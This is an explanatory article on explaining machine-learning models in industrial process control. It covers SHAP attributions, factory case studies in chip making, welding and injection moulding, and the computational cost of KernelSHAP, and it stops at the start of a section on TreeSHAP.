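# Explaining machine-learning models in industrial process control, and whether attribution can run in real time on a production line

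## What do machine-learning models do on a production line, and what does it mean to explain one?

Industrial process control means measuring a manufacturing process as it runs and adjusting it to maintain the conditions that yield good product. Factories have automated much of this work for decades with fixed rules and equations. More recently they have added machine-learning models, programs that learn from past production data how some quantities depend on others. They may predict whether a part will be defective, or choose a better pressure for the next one. Many of the more accurate models are hard to interpret. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, so nobody can tell by inspecting either model why it produced a particular output.

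Explainable AI (XAI) methods try to show why a model produced a given output, usually by identifying which inputs affected it and by how much. On a production line, an explanation has to be correct, useful to the person who receives it, and available while someone can still act on it. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

### The layers of an automated plant

The basic unit of automation is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of a heated barrel, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. Engineers often nest these loops.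 For example, an outer loop that tracks product temperature may change the set point of an inner loop that controls steam flow. One pass through a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators and engineers monitor the process on screens, where they can also change the set points.

Control loops occupy only the lower part of a plant's computing. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of the industry standard of that name, lists five levels. Level 0 is the physical process, and Level 1 is the sensors and actuators. Level 2 holds the controllers, which respond in fractions of a second. Level 3 holds the systems operators use to supervise the process, along with databases of past readings, quality laboratories and maintenance planning, all working on timescales from seconds to days. Level 4 is business planning. At Level 3, "real time" means a few seconds after an event on the shop floor,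 while at Level 4 it can mean a few hours after the end of a shift. A promise of "real-time explanation" is therefore vague unless it specifies a deadline.

Machine operators and process engineers matter most here. Operators run the equipment during a shift and respond to alarms. Engineers decide how the process should run and investigate recurring faults.

### Four uses of models

One use of machine-learning models on a production line is to predict part quality. In *Towards Cost-Optimal Zero-Defect Manufacturing in Injection Molding*, Greif, Ortner and colleagues (2026) used data from a line that moulds a high-precision spherical shell for cars out of carbon-fibre-reinforced plastic. Their main dataset records temperatures, energy use and process timings for 5,912 machine cycles, and labels each part as good or defective. The defective parts numbered 197, or 3.3 percent, so a model that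 labelled every part good would be right almost 97 percent of the time but miss every defect. The team therefore set the alarm threshold by the cost of errors, counting a missed defect as far more expensive than re-inspecting a good part.

Fault detection, or anomaly detection, monitors the state of the process or the equipment. The traditional tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time against statistical limits. Johannssen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for trustworthy intelligent process monitoring*, note that the assumptions behind such charts often fail in complex, changing processes. Charts built on AI are a strong alternative, but they do not show why they raised an alarm. Some models also identify the fault. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a neural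 network to detect from an electric current whether a small computer was running normally, with a failed fan or with too little voltage. The computer processed images in repeated cycles on a test bench, as a stand-in for factory equipment.

A third use is estimating quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, which chip makers call virtual metrology. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić describe how a model predicts a property such as the thickness of a thin film from the sensor data of the machine that deposited it, so the factory doesn't have to measure it physically.

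Models can also recommend set points or change them directly. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel et al., 2023) describes a pulp mill where operators can accept or reject the actions a model recommends. Other systems make changes without an operator's approval. *Injection Molding* (Plastics Engineering, 2026) describes a model for plastic whose flow varies from batch to batch. The model predicts the incoming material's viscosity from the injection pressure and melt temperature, then adjusts the pressure set points to match. Its predictions of part weight had errors of no more than 5 percent.

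Models that predict, detect or estimate typically run at Level 3 or on a computer beside the machine, and they read data from Level 2 without sending anything back. A model that changes pressures by itself writes to Level 2, and its mistakes reach the product before anyone sees them.

### One injection-moulding cycle

An injection-moulding machine melts plastic pellets, injects the melt into a closed mould, keeps up the pressure while the plastic shrinks (a phase called packing), lets the part cool and ejects it. In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) studied a machine that completes this cycle in about ten seconds. They varied six settings: injection speed, packing pressure, packing time, cooling time, melt temperature and mould temperature. They ran 77 combinations of settings 20 times each, producing 1,540 parts.

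In the proposed workflow, the machine makes a part while its sensors log pressures and temperatures, and a robotic arm then places the part on a scale. A model trained on earlier parts predicts the weight from the six settings. An explanation program then calculates how much each setting raised or lowered that part's predicted weight. The system uses the result to recommend new settings, which the operator can apply to later parts. The team tried a random forest and a small neural network, and both predicted weight with an average error below 0.05 percent. The study tested the models and explanations on recorded parts, whose weights the team had entered by hand in a spreadsheet. It did not measure whether the recommendations improved production.

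Muaz and colleagues also recorded the sensor readings but kept them out of the model, partly for simplicity and partly so that every input, including whichever one ranks first in the explanation, would be a machine setting an operator can change. Greif and colleagues gave their models sensor readings, and motor power and certain nozzle temperatures ranked highest in their explanations. Nozzle temperature has a set point, but motor power mostly depends on how hard the machine has to push, so an operator told that motor power "drove" a defect still has to work out what to do about it.

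### The vocabulary of explanation

Both moulding studies use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many outputs, for example that packing pressure generally matters more than cooling time, while a local explanation concerns one output. Muaz and colleagues needed local explanations because a model's average behaviour cannot account for a particular bad part.

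The most common local explanation is an attribution, a number for each input that measures how much that input moved the output away from a reference. Papers often call it feature importance. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model predicts 20.0 grams for an average part and 19.8 grams for the part being weighed. An attribution might assign −0.15 grams to packing pressure, −0.08 to melt temperature, +0.03 to cooling time and nothing to the other settings, which adds up to the difference of −0.20. SHAP, the method used in both moulding studies, splits the difference among the inputs using a rule from game theory that averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added.

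The "average part" in this example comes from background data, a set of reference examples that the analyst chooses, and the attribution depends on that choice. Suppose the light part was made at 300 bar of packing pressure. If the background data covers the whole experimental range of 250 to 550 bar, much of the part's low weight is attributed to the low pressure. Packing pressure gets an attribution of exactly zero if the background parts were all made at 300 bar, because replacing 300 with 300 changes nothing. Both attributions are correct, because each is relative to its own background data.

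Background data must also be realistic. Most attribution methods "remove" an input by replacing it with a value from the background data, and a model's response to an impossible value means little. Jutte and Odyurt replaced removed inputs with pieces of real recordings from their training data. They rejected zeros because the current signal on their machine always has some rapid fluctuation.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually used. Faithfulness says nothing about whether the model was right.

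### Three questions behind "why"

Someone who asks why a part was bad may want to know what the model based its prediction on, what physically caused the defect, or what to change. Attribution answers only the first question. That can still be valuable because models pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal link behind them. Jutte and Odyurt point out that accuracy scores cannot reveal such a pattern when it is in both the training and test data. A person who knows the machine may spot it immediately in a list of attributions.

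A faithful attribution may not identify the physical cause of a defect. If the melt is too cold, for example, it might both spoil the part and make the motor work harder to push it. A model could then predict the defect well from motor power, and a faithful attribution would rank motor power high, but limiting the power would not fix the defect. Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), a white paper from a company that sells industrial AI, concedes that XAI cannot identify causal relationships in the data and can only show which factors led a model to its decision.

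Muaz and colleagues chose the machine settings themselves and varied them independently, so a link between packing pressure and weight is unlikely to come from a hidden third factor. However, they grouped runs with the same temperatures to save time, so a slow drift in the machine could be mistaken for an effect of temperature. Ordinary production records have much less protection against misleading links, because operators change settings in response to problems and often change several at once.

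To decide what to change, an operator needs to know not only the cause but also which inputs are adjustable and what else an adjustment will disturb. Longer cooling, for example, may save the part but slow the line. Counterfactual explanations are closer in form to advice. Faubel et al. describe them as a minimal change in the input that would lead to a different outcome. However, that outcome is the model's output, so a counterfactual reflects any false pattern the model has learned. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) showed prototypes to five operators, who preferred counterfactuals together with feature importance. This is limited evidence, and it does not show that either kind of explanation led to better adjustments.

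### Who wants an explanation

Most of what researchers know about demand for explanations comes from interviews, many of them conducted by automation suppliers. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set, with 36 interviews. All its authors worked at Siemens. Siemens also used the interviews for a white paper, in which it counts 21 of the 36 participants as its own and ends by recommending its own products. Eleven participants were data scientists, one was an expert in the production process, and none was a machine operator.

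The best source on operators is EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025 and was led by ABB, a maker of control systems. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a leaflet from the programme behind the project, the partners observed and interviewed people at their workplaces across eight use cases. The project's 2025 guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that operators wanted to see how a situation compared with similar ones in the past and how certain a forecast was. In tests of a dashboard for ore flotation, a step in mineral processing, operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of models, and not all of them understood the uncertainty band. The guidebook also reports that feature importance often rests on correlation, while operators think in terms of cause and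 effect.

Other evidence supports this less directly. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) draws on interviews in factories, where two interviewees considered graphs and dashboards useless for operators. One of them, a process engineer and supervisor who had started out as an operator, thought new operators would welcome any help, including explanations. All the interviewees expected experienced staff to find some of the system's decisions obvious. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory workers and AI, argues that attributions make sense to data scientists but rarely show an operator what to do.

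Process engineers have more time and a different job. The supervisor in the 2022 interviews expected them to examine the model as a whole and every case that went wrong, but not every decision. Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chip maker Infineon, where Mević works, and found that their needs differed by role. The two who kept production running wanted to know what was currently wrong and where to look, including whether the system had detected a maintenance job or a change of product. The two who developed new processes wanted to know how the model reaches its results, how confident it is, and what would happen if they changed a parameter. None of the four asked for attribution scores, but this finding deserves caution because the interviews lasted about 15 minutes, the questions did not mention attribution, and AI played almost no part in their daily work.

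Existing methods serve model developers best. In interviews by Decker and colleagues, data scientists who favoured XAI already used it to debug models and trace errors, though others doubted the methods and relied on performance figures alone. Jutte and Odyurt used attributions to find that their fault detector depended mainly on the local level of the current, and that its errors clustered where the levels of normal and faulty operation overlapped. They gave the model longer stretches of signal, and accuracy rose from 83.8 to 92.3 percent. Developers can wait hours for such an explanation, so speed matters much less to them than to an operator.

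Auditors' demand for explanations is the least certain. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and according to the EXPLAIN guidebook, this will probably affect industrial uses that involve safety. Yet Decker and colleagues found little evidence on whether explanations help with audits, since their interviewees did not know what audits of industrial AI would look like. Some thought a certifier should test the system on hidden data and ignore how it works inside, while others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Safety engineers, who build their arguments on causes, were mostly unfamiliar with XAI, and the interviewees did not think XAI alone could show that a system is safe.

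## What have explanations been used for in factories, and what did they change?

Factories can use explanations offline or for each part as it is made, and only per-part use needs attributions in real time. In offline use, engineers train a model on records of past production and study its attributions to find where the process loses quality. This work can take weeks, and its findings can change how the factory makes every later part. In per-part use, a program explains each prediction while the machine makes the part, so that an operator can adjust a setting, pull the part aside or dismiss an alarm.

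Both uses can rely on the same method, but an operator looking at one bad part needs a more accurate attribution than an engineer working offline. The engineer usually averages thousands of local attributions into a global ranking, so random errors partly cancel out, while the operator has only one attribution to go on.

### Most published work is offline

Di Bonito, Campanile and colleagues (2024), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Engineering*, reviewed 100 papers from fields such as chemical, mechanical and aerospace engineering. Fault diagnosis was the most common application, and few papers dealt with control or optimisation. The reviewers concluded that more of the work was done offline than as part of running a process. About 40 percent of the papers used data from industrial plants, and the rest used laboratory experiments, simulations, published datasets or mixtures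 of these. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers found by August 2024, so it would miss companies that explain predictions on their own lines without publishing anything about it.

The findings are similar in 3D printing. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Additive Manufacturing*, reviewed 38 studies, of which 22 used SHAP and 15 concerned quality control. They call the technology ready for industrial deployment, but base this on how accurately the models predict. They acknowledge that the accuracy figures come mainly from controlled, retrospective tests, with little evidence on how well the models work on other machines or when the process drifts. Only eight of the studies measured the quality of the explanations.

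Some offline studies only interpret the model. Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2026), in *Explainable AI-driven quality and condition monitoring in smart manufacturing*, explained models that detect casting defects, surface defects and abnormal machine sounds, and stated that they did not aim to improve them. Gim and Turng (2023), in *Interpretation of the effect of transient process data on part quality*, identified which sections of the pressure and temperature curves recorded in an injection mould contributed most to predictions of four quality measures. They suggested that engineers could use the results to optimise the process. Developers have also used explanations to choose which inputs to remove from a model. In *Enhancing Manufacturing Quality Prediction Models through the Integration of Explainability Methods*, Gross, Spieker and colleagues (2024) cut a milling model's error from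 4.58 to 4.4 percent by dropping low-ranked inputs.

The best evidence that explanations can improve production comes from a chip factory. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes how the factory changed its process in response to attributions and measured the result. The table compares this case with three others that also applied SHAP to tree-based models and real production data.

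| Case | Data | Prediction | Source of the measured gain | Did anyone change the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power chips, Switzerland (Senoner and colleagues) | 1,197 batches | Share of working chips | Use of better machines, which the attributions helped to identify | Yes, and measured the outcome |
| Spot welds, German carmaker | 17,710 welds | Ejection of molten metal | No gain measured | No |
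| Moulded car parts (Greif and colleagues) | 5,912 cycles | Defective part | Artificial training examples and a lower alarm threshold | No |
| Moulded parts, German plant | Two weeks of production | Part weight | Additional input features | No |

### Rerouting wafers in a chip factory

Hitachi ABB Power Grids makes transistor chips for power equipment in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Each batch of 25 silicon wafers goes through 200 processes, and only an electrical test at the end shows which chips work. The yield is the share of chips that pass. Senoner and colleagues had 3,614 measurements and the yield for each batch. To keep the true yields secret, the company had rescaled them from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best. The average rescaled yield was 82.1.

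Simple correlations did not help the engineers much, since only one of the 3,614 measurements had a correlation with yield above 0.25. The team therefore trained a gradient-boosting model, which adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On batches held back from training, its average error was 6.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the best linear model and 9.1 for guessing the average yield.

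The team then used the SHAP values to rank the processes. For each measurement, they averaged the absolute SHAP values over all the training batches, then added up these averages for all the measurements in each process. Using absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out when a measurement helps some batches and harms others. The two processes that stood out were an implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon to change how it conducts and scored 4.18, and an etching step, which removes material from the surface and scored 2.30. Of the 200 processes, 159 scored below 0.1.

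Engineers could not adjust the measurements in these two steps directly. They suggested that the readings might depend on which machine did the work, since the factory had three for implantation and four for etching. The team then averaged the attributions by machine, this time keeping the signs. Two implantation machines lowered the predicted yield by 13.4 and 11.4 points on average, while the third raised it by 2.4. Two etching machines lowered it by about 13 points each, and the other two had effects close to zero. The proposed remedy was to send wafers to the best machine in each step and use the others for processes where they seemed to do no harm.

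Hitachi ABB tested this on a new batch of 24 wafers, split into four groups of six. The groups differed only in which machines handled the two steps:

- Poor machines in both steps gave a yield score of 38.2.
- The better implantation machine alone raised it to 50.6.
- The better etching machine alone raised it to 85.7.
- Better machines in both steps gave 86.0.

Nearly all the improvement came from the etching machine, although the implantation step had ranked higher. Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking also reflects how often the factory had used each machine, and the poorly performing implantation machines had handled more of the past batches. A high rank therefore meant that a process accounted for much of the past variation in yield, but not necessarily that changing it would most improve the next batch.

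Because conditions were otherwise the same for all the wafers, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of machine affected yield. The study's headline figure, a 21.7 percent reduction in yield loss, is less certain. It compares the yield of the six wafers in the best group, 86.0, with the average of past batches, 82.1. Past batches had a standard deviation of 12.3, so another batch could have been several points higher or lower for unrelated reasons.

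The attributions did not show what was wrong with the machines. The company's experts suggested that particles were contaminating wafers in the poorly performing implantation machines, and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine was scratching wafers.

Hitachi ABB then applied the method to a different chip whose low yield nobody could explain. The attributions pointed to two etching processes that the company's usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had missed. Engineers changed both processes, and yield loss in normal production was 51.3 percent lower in July–August 2020 than in February–June. The comparison had no control group, so other changes in the factory may have contributed.

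The explanation deserves only part of the credit. A linear model found the implantation step but gave the etching step no weight, and it found nothing for the second chip. A single decision tree missed the harm done by one of the poor etching machines. The factory therefore needed a more flexible model, and SHAP made that model usable by reducing thousands of measurements to two processes worth investigating. Engineers still had to think of a remedy and test it. Senoner and colleagues stress that their method works from correlations and cannot find a fault that never varies. For example, if an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the records contain no batches made at the right one for comparison.

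The changes took place on a working production line, but the analysis behind them was offline. Computing attributions for all 957 training batches took about a second on an office computer. The analysis did not need to be that fast, because the machines' faults persisted from batch to batch.

### Looking for the cause of bad spot welds

Car factories join steel sheets by clamping them between two electrodes and passing a current that melts the metal where the sheets touch. Sometimes molten metal bursts out, a fault called expulsion. Possible causes include worn electrodes, surface dirt and a gap between the sheets. Researchers working with a German carmaker studied 17,710 welds made by six robots in series production. They chose a dataset in which 44.6 percent of the welds had expulsion, which may not be the factory's usual rate.

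The researchers trained models on two versions of the data. The first contained only information available before each weld, such as its position on the car, the type of steel and the state of the electrodes. A gradient-boosting model trained on this version classified 81 percent of the test welds correctly. The second added measurements taken during and after the weld, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

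That near-perfect score is less impressive because the model could score well by recovering the rule used to label the welds. The researchers had labelled a weld as an expulsion partly by looking for a sudden drop in its electrical resistance, and the added measurements included summaries of the same resistance curve. Features of that curve had the highest SHAP values, which helps confirm that the model detects expulsion but gives an engineer little idea of how to prevent it.

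Attributions for the pre-weld model were more useful. Weld position ranked first, followed by the number of welds made before the factory dressed the electrode tips, which means restoring their worn surfaces. Weld positions can't be changed just because the model ranks them as important, so the researchers counted expulsions by position and welding station. Two of the six stations had expulsion rates above 70 percent at every position, which suggested either a fault at those stations or something about the parts they were welding.

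Another highly ranked input was how far the arm of the welding gun bends under load. Stations with more flexible guns tended to have more expulsions, and the researchers suggested that three of these stations might need stiffer guns to press the sheets together. However, one station had a flexible gun and few expulsions. The comparison covers only six stations, and the data lacked details of the parts' geometry that might explain the differences.

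The researchers did not test whether installing a stiffer gun would reduce expulsions, leaving that for later work. SHAP narrowed the search and led to a plausible hypothesis, but much of the remaining analysis relied on simple counts by station. The researchers did not run the model on the live line.

### Setting a defect threshold by cost

In their work on moulded car parts, Greif and colleagues assumed that a missed defect costs €100 and re-inspecting a good part costs €0.50. If the model accurately gives a part a probability *p* of being defective, letting it through has an expected cost of 100*p* euros, and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.5(1 − *p*) euros. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is above about 0.5 percent, far below the usual default threshold of 50 percent.

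The team tried 50 thresholds between 0 and 1 and found the lowest cost at 0.02. Because the training data contained so few defects, they combined this threshold with SMOTE, which creates artificial defective examples by interpolating between real ones. On a test set of 1,183 parts, 39 of them defective, the combined method missed an average of 2.0 defects, compared with 3.2 for the plain model, but it flagged about 86 good parts as defective instead of 24.

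Average cost fell from €333.79 to €226.76, a reduction of about 32 percent. Greif and colleagues claim a saving of more than 75 percent in their abstract, which these averages do not support. Tuning the threshold without the artificial examples produced a higher cost than the plain model, at €463.44. The team calculated all these amounts from recorded data and assumed prices for the two errors, and did not measure any saving in the factory.

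The team used SHAP to examine what the models had learned, and it did not contribute to the reduction. They took the high ranking of motor power and nozzle temperature as confirmation that the models were not relying on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, since high motor power may be only a symptom of the defect.

The attributions for heating power also differed between two gradient-boosting models, CatBoost and XGBoost. Higher values pushed CatBoost towards predicting a defect and XGBoost towards predicting a good part, although both models were accurate and had been trained on the same data. An engineer deciding whether to increase or reduce heating power would have received opposite hints depending on the model.

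Importance scores were more helpful in explaining why earlier training helped one model on a new dataset but not another. The team wanted to reuse models on a second dataset that shared only two inputs with the first, injection time and dosing time. A third gradient-boosting model, LightGBM, reached stable performance with about 200 examples from the new dataset, while a version trained from scratch needed more than 450. CatBoost gained nothing from its earlier training. The two shared inputs accounted for 88 percent of LightGBM's total importance but only 29 percent of CatBoost's. Much of what CatBoost had learned therefore depended on measurements that the second dataset lacked. This is useful to a developer choosing a model for several machines, but an operator can't learn from it how to make a better part.

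### Improving a weight prediction

At a German injection-moulding plant, researchers used two weeks of data from 2022 to predict each part's weight. Weight is quick to measure, and a part with the right weight is likely to have the right dimensions. They began with a random forest and 11 inputs, each a single number per part. SHAP ranked cycle time first, but the plant treated cycle time as a result of the process, not a setting, so the researchers looked further down the ranking for inputs that operators could adjust.

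The researchers picked two inputs, melt temperature and set pressure. Melt temperature ranked high across all parts. Set pressure ranked low overall, but local attributions showed that it contributed to the predictions for parts with unusual weights. The machine had recorded each input as a curve over time, and the researchers calculated 12 summary features from each curve, including the average, trend, variation, and skewness (how lopsided the values are). They then trained a new random forest with the extra features.

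The mean squared error fell from 0.01025 to 0.00251. The researchers had scaled the weights to have a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from about 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. The first model already accounted for 98.9 percent of the variation in weight, and the second for 99.7 percent.

The improvement came from the new features. SHAP helped the researchers decide which curves to summarise, but they did not test whether these were good choices. The plant also had curves for mould temperature and maximum pressure, and an obvious comparison would have been to summarise all four, which requires no explanation method.

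Adding the features also changed the explanation, although nothing had changed on the machine. The skewness of the set pressure now ranked first, and cycle time became much less important. The earlier ranking might have led an operator to watch cycle time, while the new one pointed to an uneven pressure curve, which no single setting controls. The researchers proposed a procedure in which operators find the influential inputs, concentrate on the adjustable ones and watch how they change over time. They did not try it with operators or change the process, so although the study improved the prediction of weight, it did not show that weight could be controlled better.

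### Attempts to explain individual parts

Researchers have designed systems that explain individual outcomes, but those described here have not shown a benefit during production. An early example is *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020), in which Mehdiyev and Fettke worked with a medium-sized company that builds tools and fixtures. A neural network predicted whether a planned part would pass inspection, using inputs such as the number of production steps, the planned set-up time and the average energy use per step.

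For each prediction, the system gave Shapley values and a plot of how the prediction would change if one input varied while the others stayed the same. It was intended for production planners, who would compare the explanation with their own expertise and look for ways to prevent a failure. Little real production data was available at the time, so Mehdiyev and Fettke generated partly artificial data based on the company's records and advice from its experts. Planning allows much more time for an explanation than a moulding machine that finishes a part every few seconds.

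The German plant's local attributions also covered individual parts, but the researchers produced them from stored data. Muaz and colleagues proposed a workflow that comes closer to per-part use, but they tested it only on recorded parts.

The value of faster explanations depends on the kind of fault. At Hitachi ABB, the same machines were damaging wafers batch after batch, so explaining each batch as it was made would mostly have repeated the same finding. Explaining each part is more useful when causes change too quickly for an offline study to keep up, such as when the flow of recycled plastic varies between deliveries. Even then, it can help only if the operator has a setting to change and the cause is still present when the next part is made.

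## How do attribution methods work, and how much computation does each need?

The time a local explanation takes depends mainly on how many times the explanation program runs the model. Predicting a part's weight takes one run, while explaining that prediction can take from one extra run to more than a hundred thousand. These counts follow from how each method works, so they are the same on any computer, unlike times in seconds.

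The basic unit of computation is a model evaluation, which means running the model once on one set of input values. For a neural network, this is also called a forward pass. Some methods add a backward pass, which works back through the network's layers to calculate gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs and takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. For decision trees, the natural unit is an elementary step inside a tree.

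### The Shapley value

The SHAP methods all use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In an invented example, a model predicts that a moulded part will weigh 0.10 grams more than a reference part made with a different packing time (A), melt temperature (B) and cooling time (C). To divide the 0.10 grams among the three settings, a program runs the model on artificial parts that mix the two sets of values. In each artificial part, the settings that take the new part's values are called a coalition, and the rest keep the reference values.

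The model's predictions, in units of 0.01 grams above the reference, are 0 for the empty coalition, 4 for A alone, 2 for B alone, and 10 for A and B together. Adding C changes none of these predictions. The effect of packing time (A) therefore depends on which settings have already changed. It adds 4 to the prediction for the reference part, but 8 once the melt temperature (B) has changed. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a setting's effect over every order in which the settings could change.

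| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The attributions are 6 for packing time, 4 for melt temperature and 0 for cooling time, which add up to the full difference of 10. Packing time and melt temperature have separate effects of 4 and 2. The remaining 4 units are their interaction, which appears only when both change. Whichever of the two changes later gets all 4 units, and each is later in half of the orders, so each gets 2 on average. Packing time therefore gets 4 + 2 = 6, and melt temperature gets 2 + 2 = 4.

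In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether people find an equal split natural. They showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a disease risk was high only for patients with both a fever and a cough. When asked to divide the extra risk between the two symptoms, participants most often split it equally. That case was symmetrical, so the result is weak evidence of how an operator would read attributions of 6 and 4. Those two numbers don't show that 4 of the 10 units would disappear if either setting went back to its reference value. Lundberg and colleagues also defined interaction values, which list such shared effects separately, but for tree models these multiply the computation by the number of inputs.

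For input *i*, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

In this formula, *d* is the number of inputs, *S* is a coalition that does not contain *i*, *s* is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the coalition's value. The sum covers all such coalitions. The difference in brackets is what *i* adds to the coalition, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a coalition of one and 1/3 for a coalition of two. For packing time, the formula gives 4/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 8/3 = 6, the same value as in the table.

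Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that give each input one number and add them up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The base value plus the attributions must equal the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, its attribution must not fall. The proof applies only once someone has decided what *v*(*S*) means, though it is often taken as a reason to prefer SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this decision is often the most consequential one.

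An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and *d* inputs have 2ᵈ coalitions. The reference is usually a set of background rows rather than a single part, so the program evaluates each coalition once per row and averages the results. The six settings that Muaz and colleagues varied on their moulding machine have 64 coalitions, which require up to 6,400 model evaluations with 100 background rows. With 20 inputs and the same 100 rows, there are more than a million coalitions and over 100 million evaluations. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about 15 to 20 inputs.

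### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values without evaluating every coalition. It works with any model, because it only needs to supply inputs and read outputs. The steps are:

1. Choose a set of coalitions. If there are too many to use them all, sample some at random, but always include the empty and full ones.
2. For each coalition, keep the new part's values for the inputs in it and fill in the others from a background row. Run the model, repeat this for every row and average the predictions.
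3. Fit a linear regression that has one number per input and estimates a coalition's value by adding up the numbers for the inputs in it. Force the numbers for all the inputs to add up to the full difference.
4. Use the fitted numbers as the attributions.

The regression gives a coalition of *s* of the *d* inputs the weight (*d* − 1) / (*N* × *s* × (*d* − *s*)), where *N* is the number of coalitions of that size. With six inputs, a coalition of one or five has six times the weight of a coalition of three. The smallest and largest coalitions are the most informative because they show what happens when only one input changes or only one stays at its reference value.

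In the invented example, all coalitions of one or two settings have the same weight, and the best fit is 6, 4 and 0. The fit is imperfect because no sum of separate numbers can reproduce an interaction. For instance, it gives packing time alone a value of 6, where the model predicted 4. The fitted numbers still equal the Shapley values exactly. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives this result, which holds when the regression includes every coalition.

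The SHAP library's default is 2*d* + 2,048 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 inputs. With six machine settings, KernelSHAP is therefore exact and needs the 6,400 evaluations above.

Explaining a model that reads sensor data over time takes much more computation. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) examines a neural network that detects attacks on a small-scale water treatment plant. The researchers encoded each second of readings from the plant's sensors, valves and pumps as 69 values, and the network receives ten seconds at a time. KernelSHAP treats each value at each second as a separate input, which makes 690 inputs, and the number of possible coalitions has 208 digits. The library uses 3,428 of them by default (2 × 690 + 2,048), so an explanation with 40 background rows would take 137,120 evaluations. With the 500 rows that the researchers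 used when checking the quality of the explanations, it would take 1,714,000.

After the model runs, the method fits a regression. The computation for this step grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but it is usually a small part of the total.

### Why repeated explanations differ

Suppose a program estimates the attributions in the moulding example from one random order instead of all six. Half the time, packing time will come before melt temperature in that order, and the program will report 4 for packing time and 6 for melt temperature, which reverses the correct ranking. If it averages three random orders, the ranking will still be reversed one time in eight. KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders, but its results can vary in the same way. An operator who requests two explanations of the same prediction by the same model may see a different setting ranked first in each.

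Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this error by explaining one prediction about a person's income 250 times. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. They proved that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP falls in proportion to the number of sampled coalitions, and they assumed the same rate for the standard version. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. For the water plant's 690 inputs, this would raise the number of evaluations from 137,120 to 548,480.

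More inputs also require more samples. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports tests that ran each method ten times on randomly generated datasets of increasing size. KernelSHAP's sample count had to grow in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the relative variation in its attributions constant. Attributions from a very small sample can be unstable even when there are few inputs. In *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), Basaran and Dressler used only 16 samples to keep SHAP fast when explaining a model that predicts data rates in a mobile network. The attributions varied from run to run, and taking enough samples to stabilise them was too slow for their purpose.

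Covert and Lee sampled coalitions in opposite pairs, which reduced the variation in the results for the same number of evaluations. If the program draws packing time alone, for example, it also evaluates melt temperature and cooling time together. They also showed how a program can estimate the uncertainty in its results as it runs and stop once that uncertainty is small enough. On a production line, such an estimate could show whether the gap between the two highest-ranked settings is larger than the sampling error.

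A simpler remedy is to fix the seed of the random number generator, so that the program draws the same coalitions every time. This makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, and the operator no longer sees it vary between runs, which was the only visible sign of its uncertainty.

### TreeSHAP

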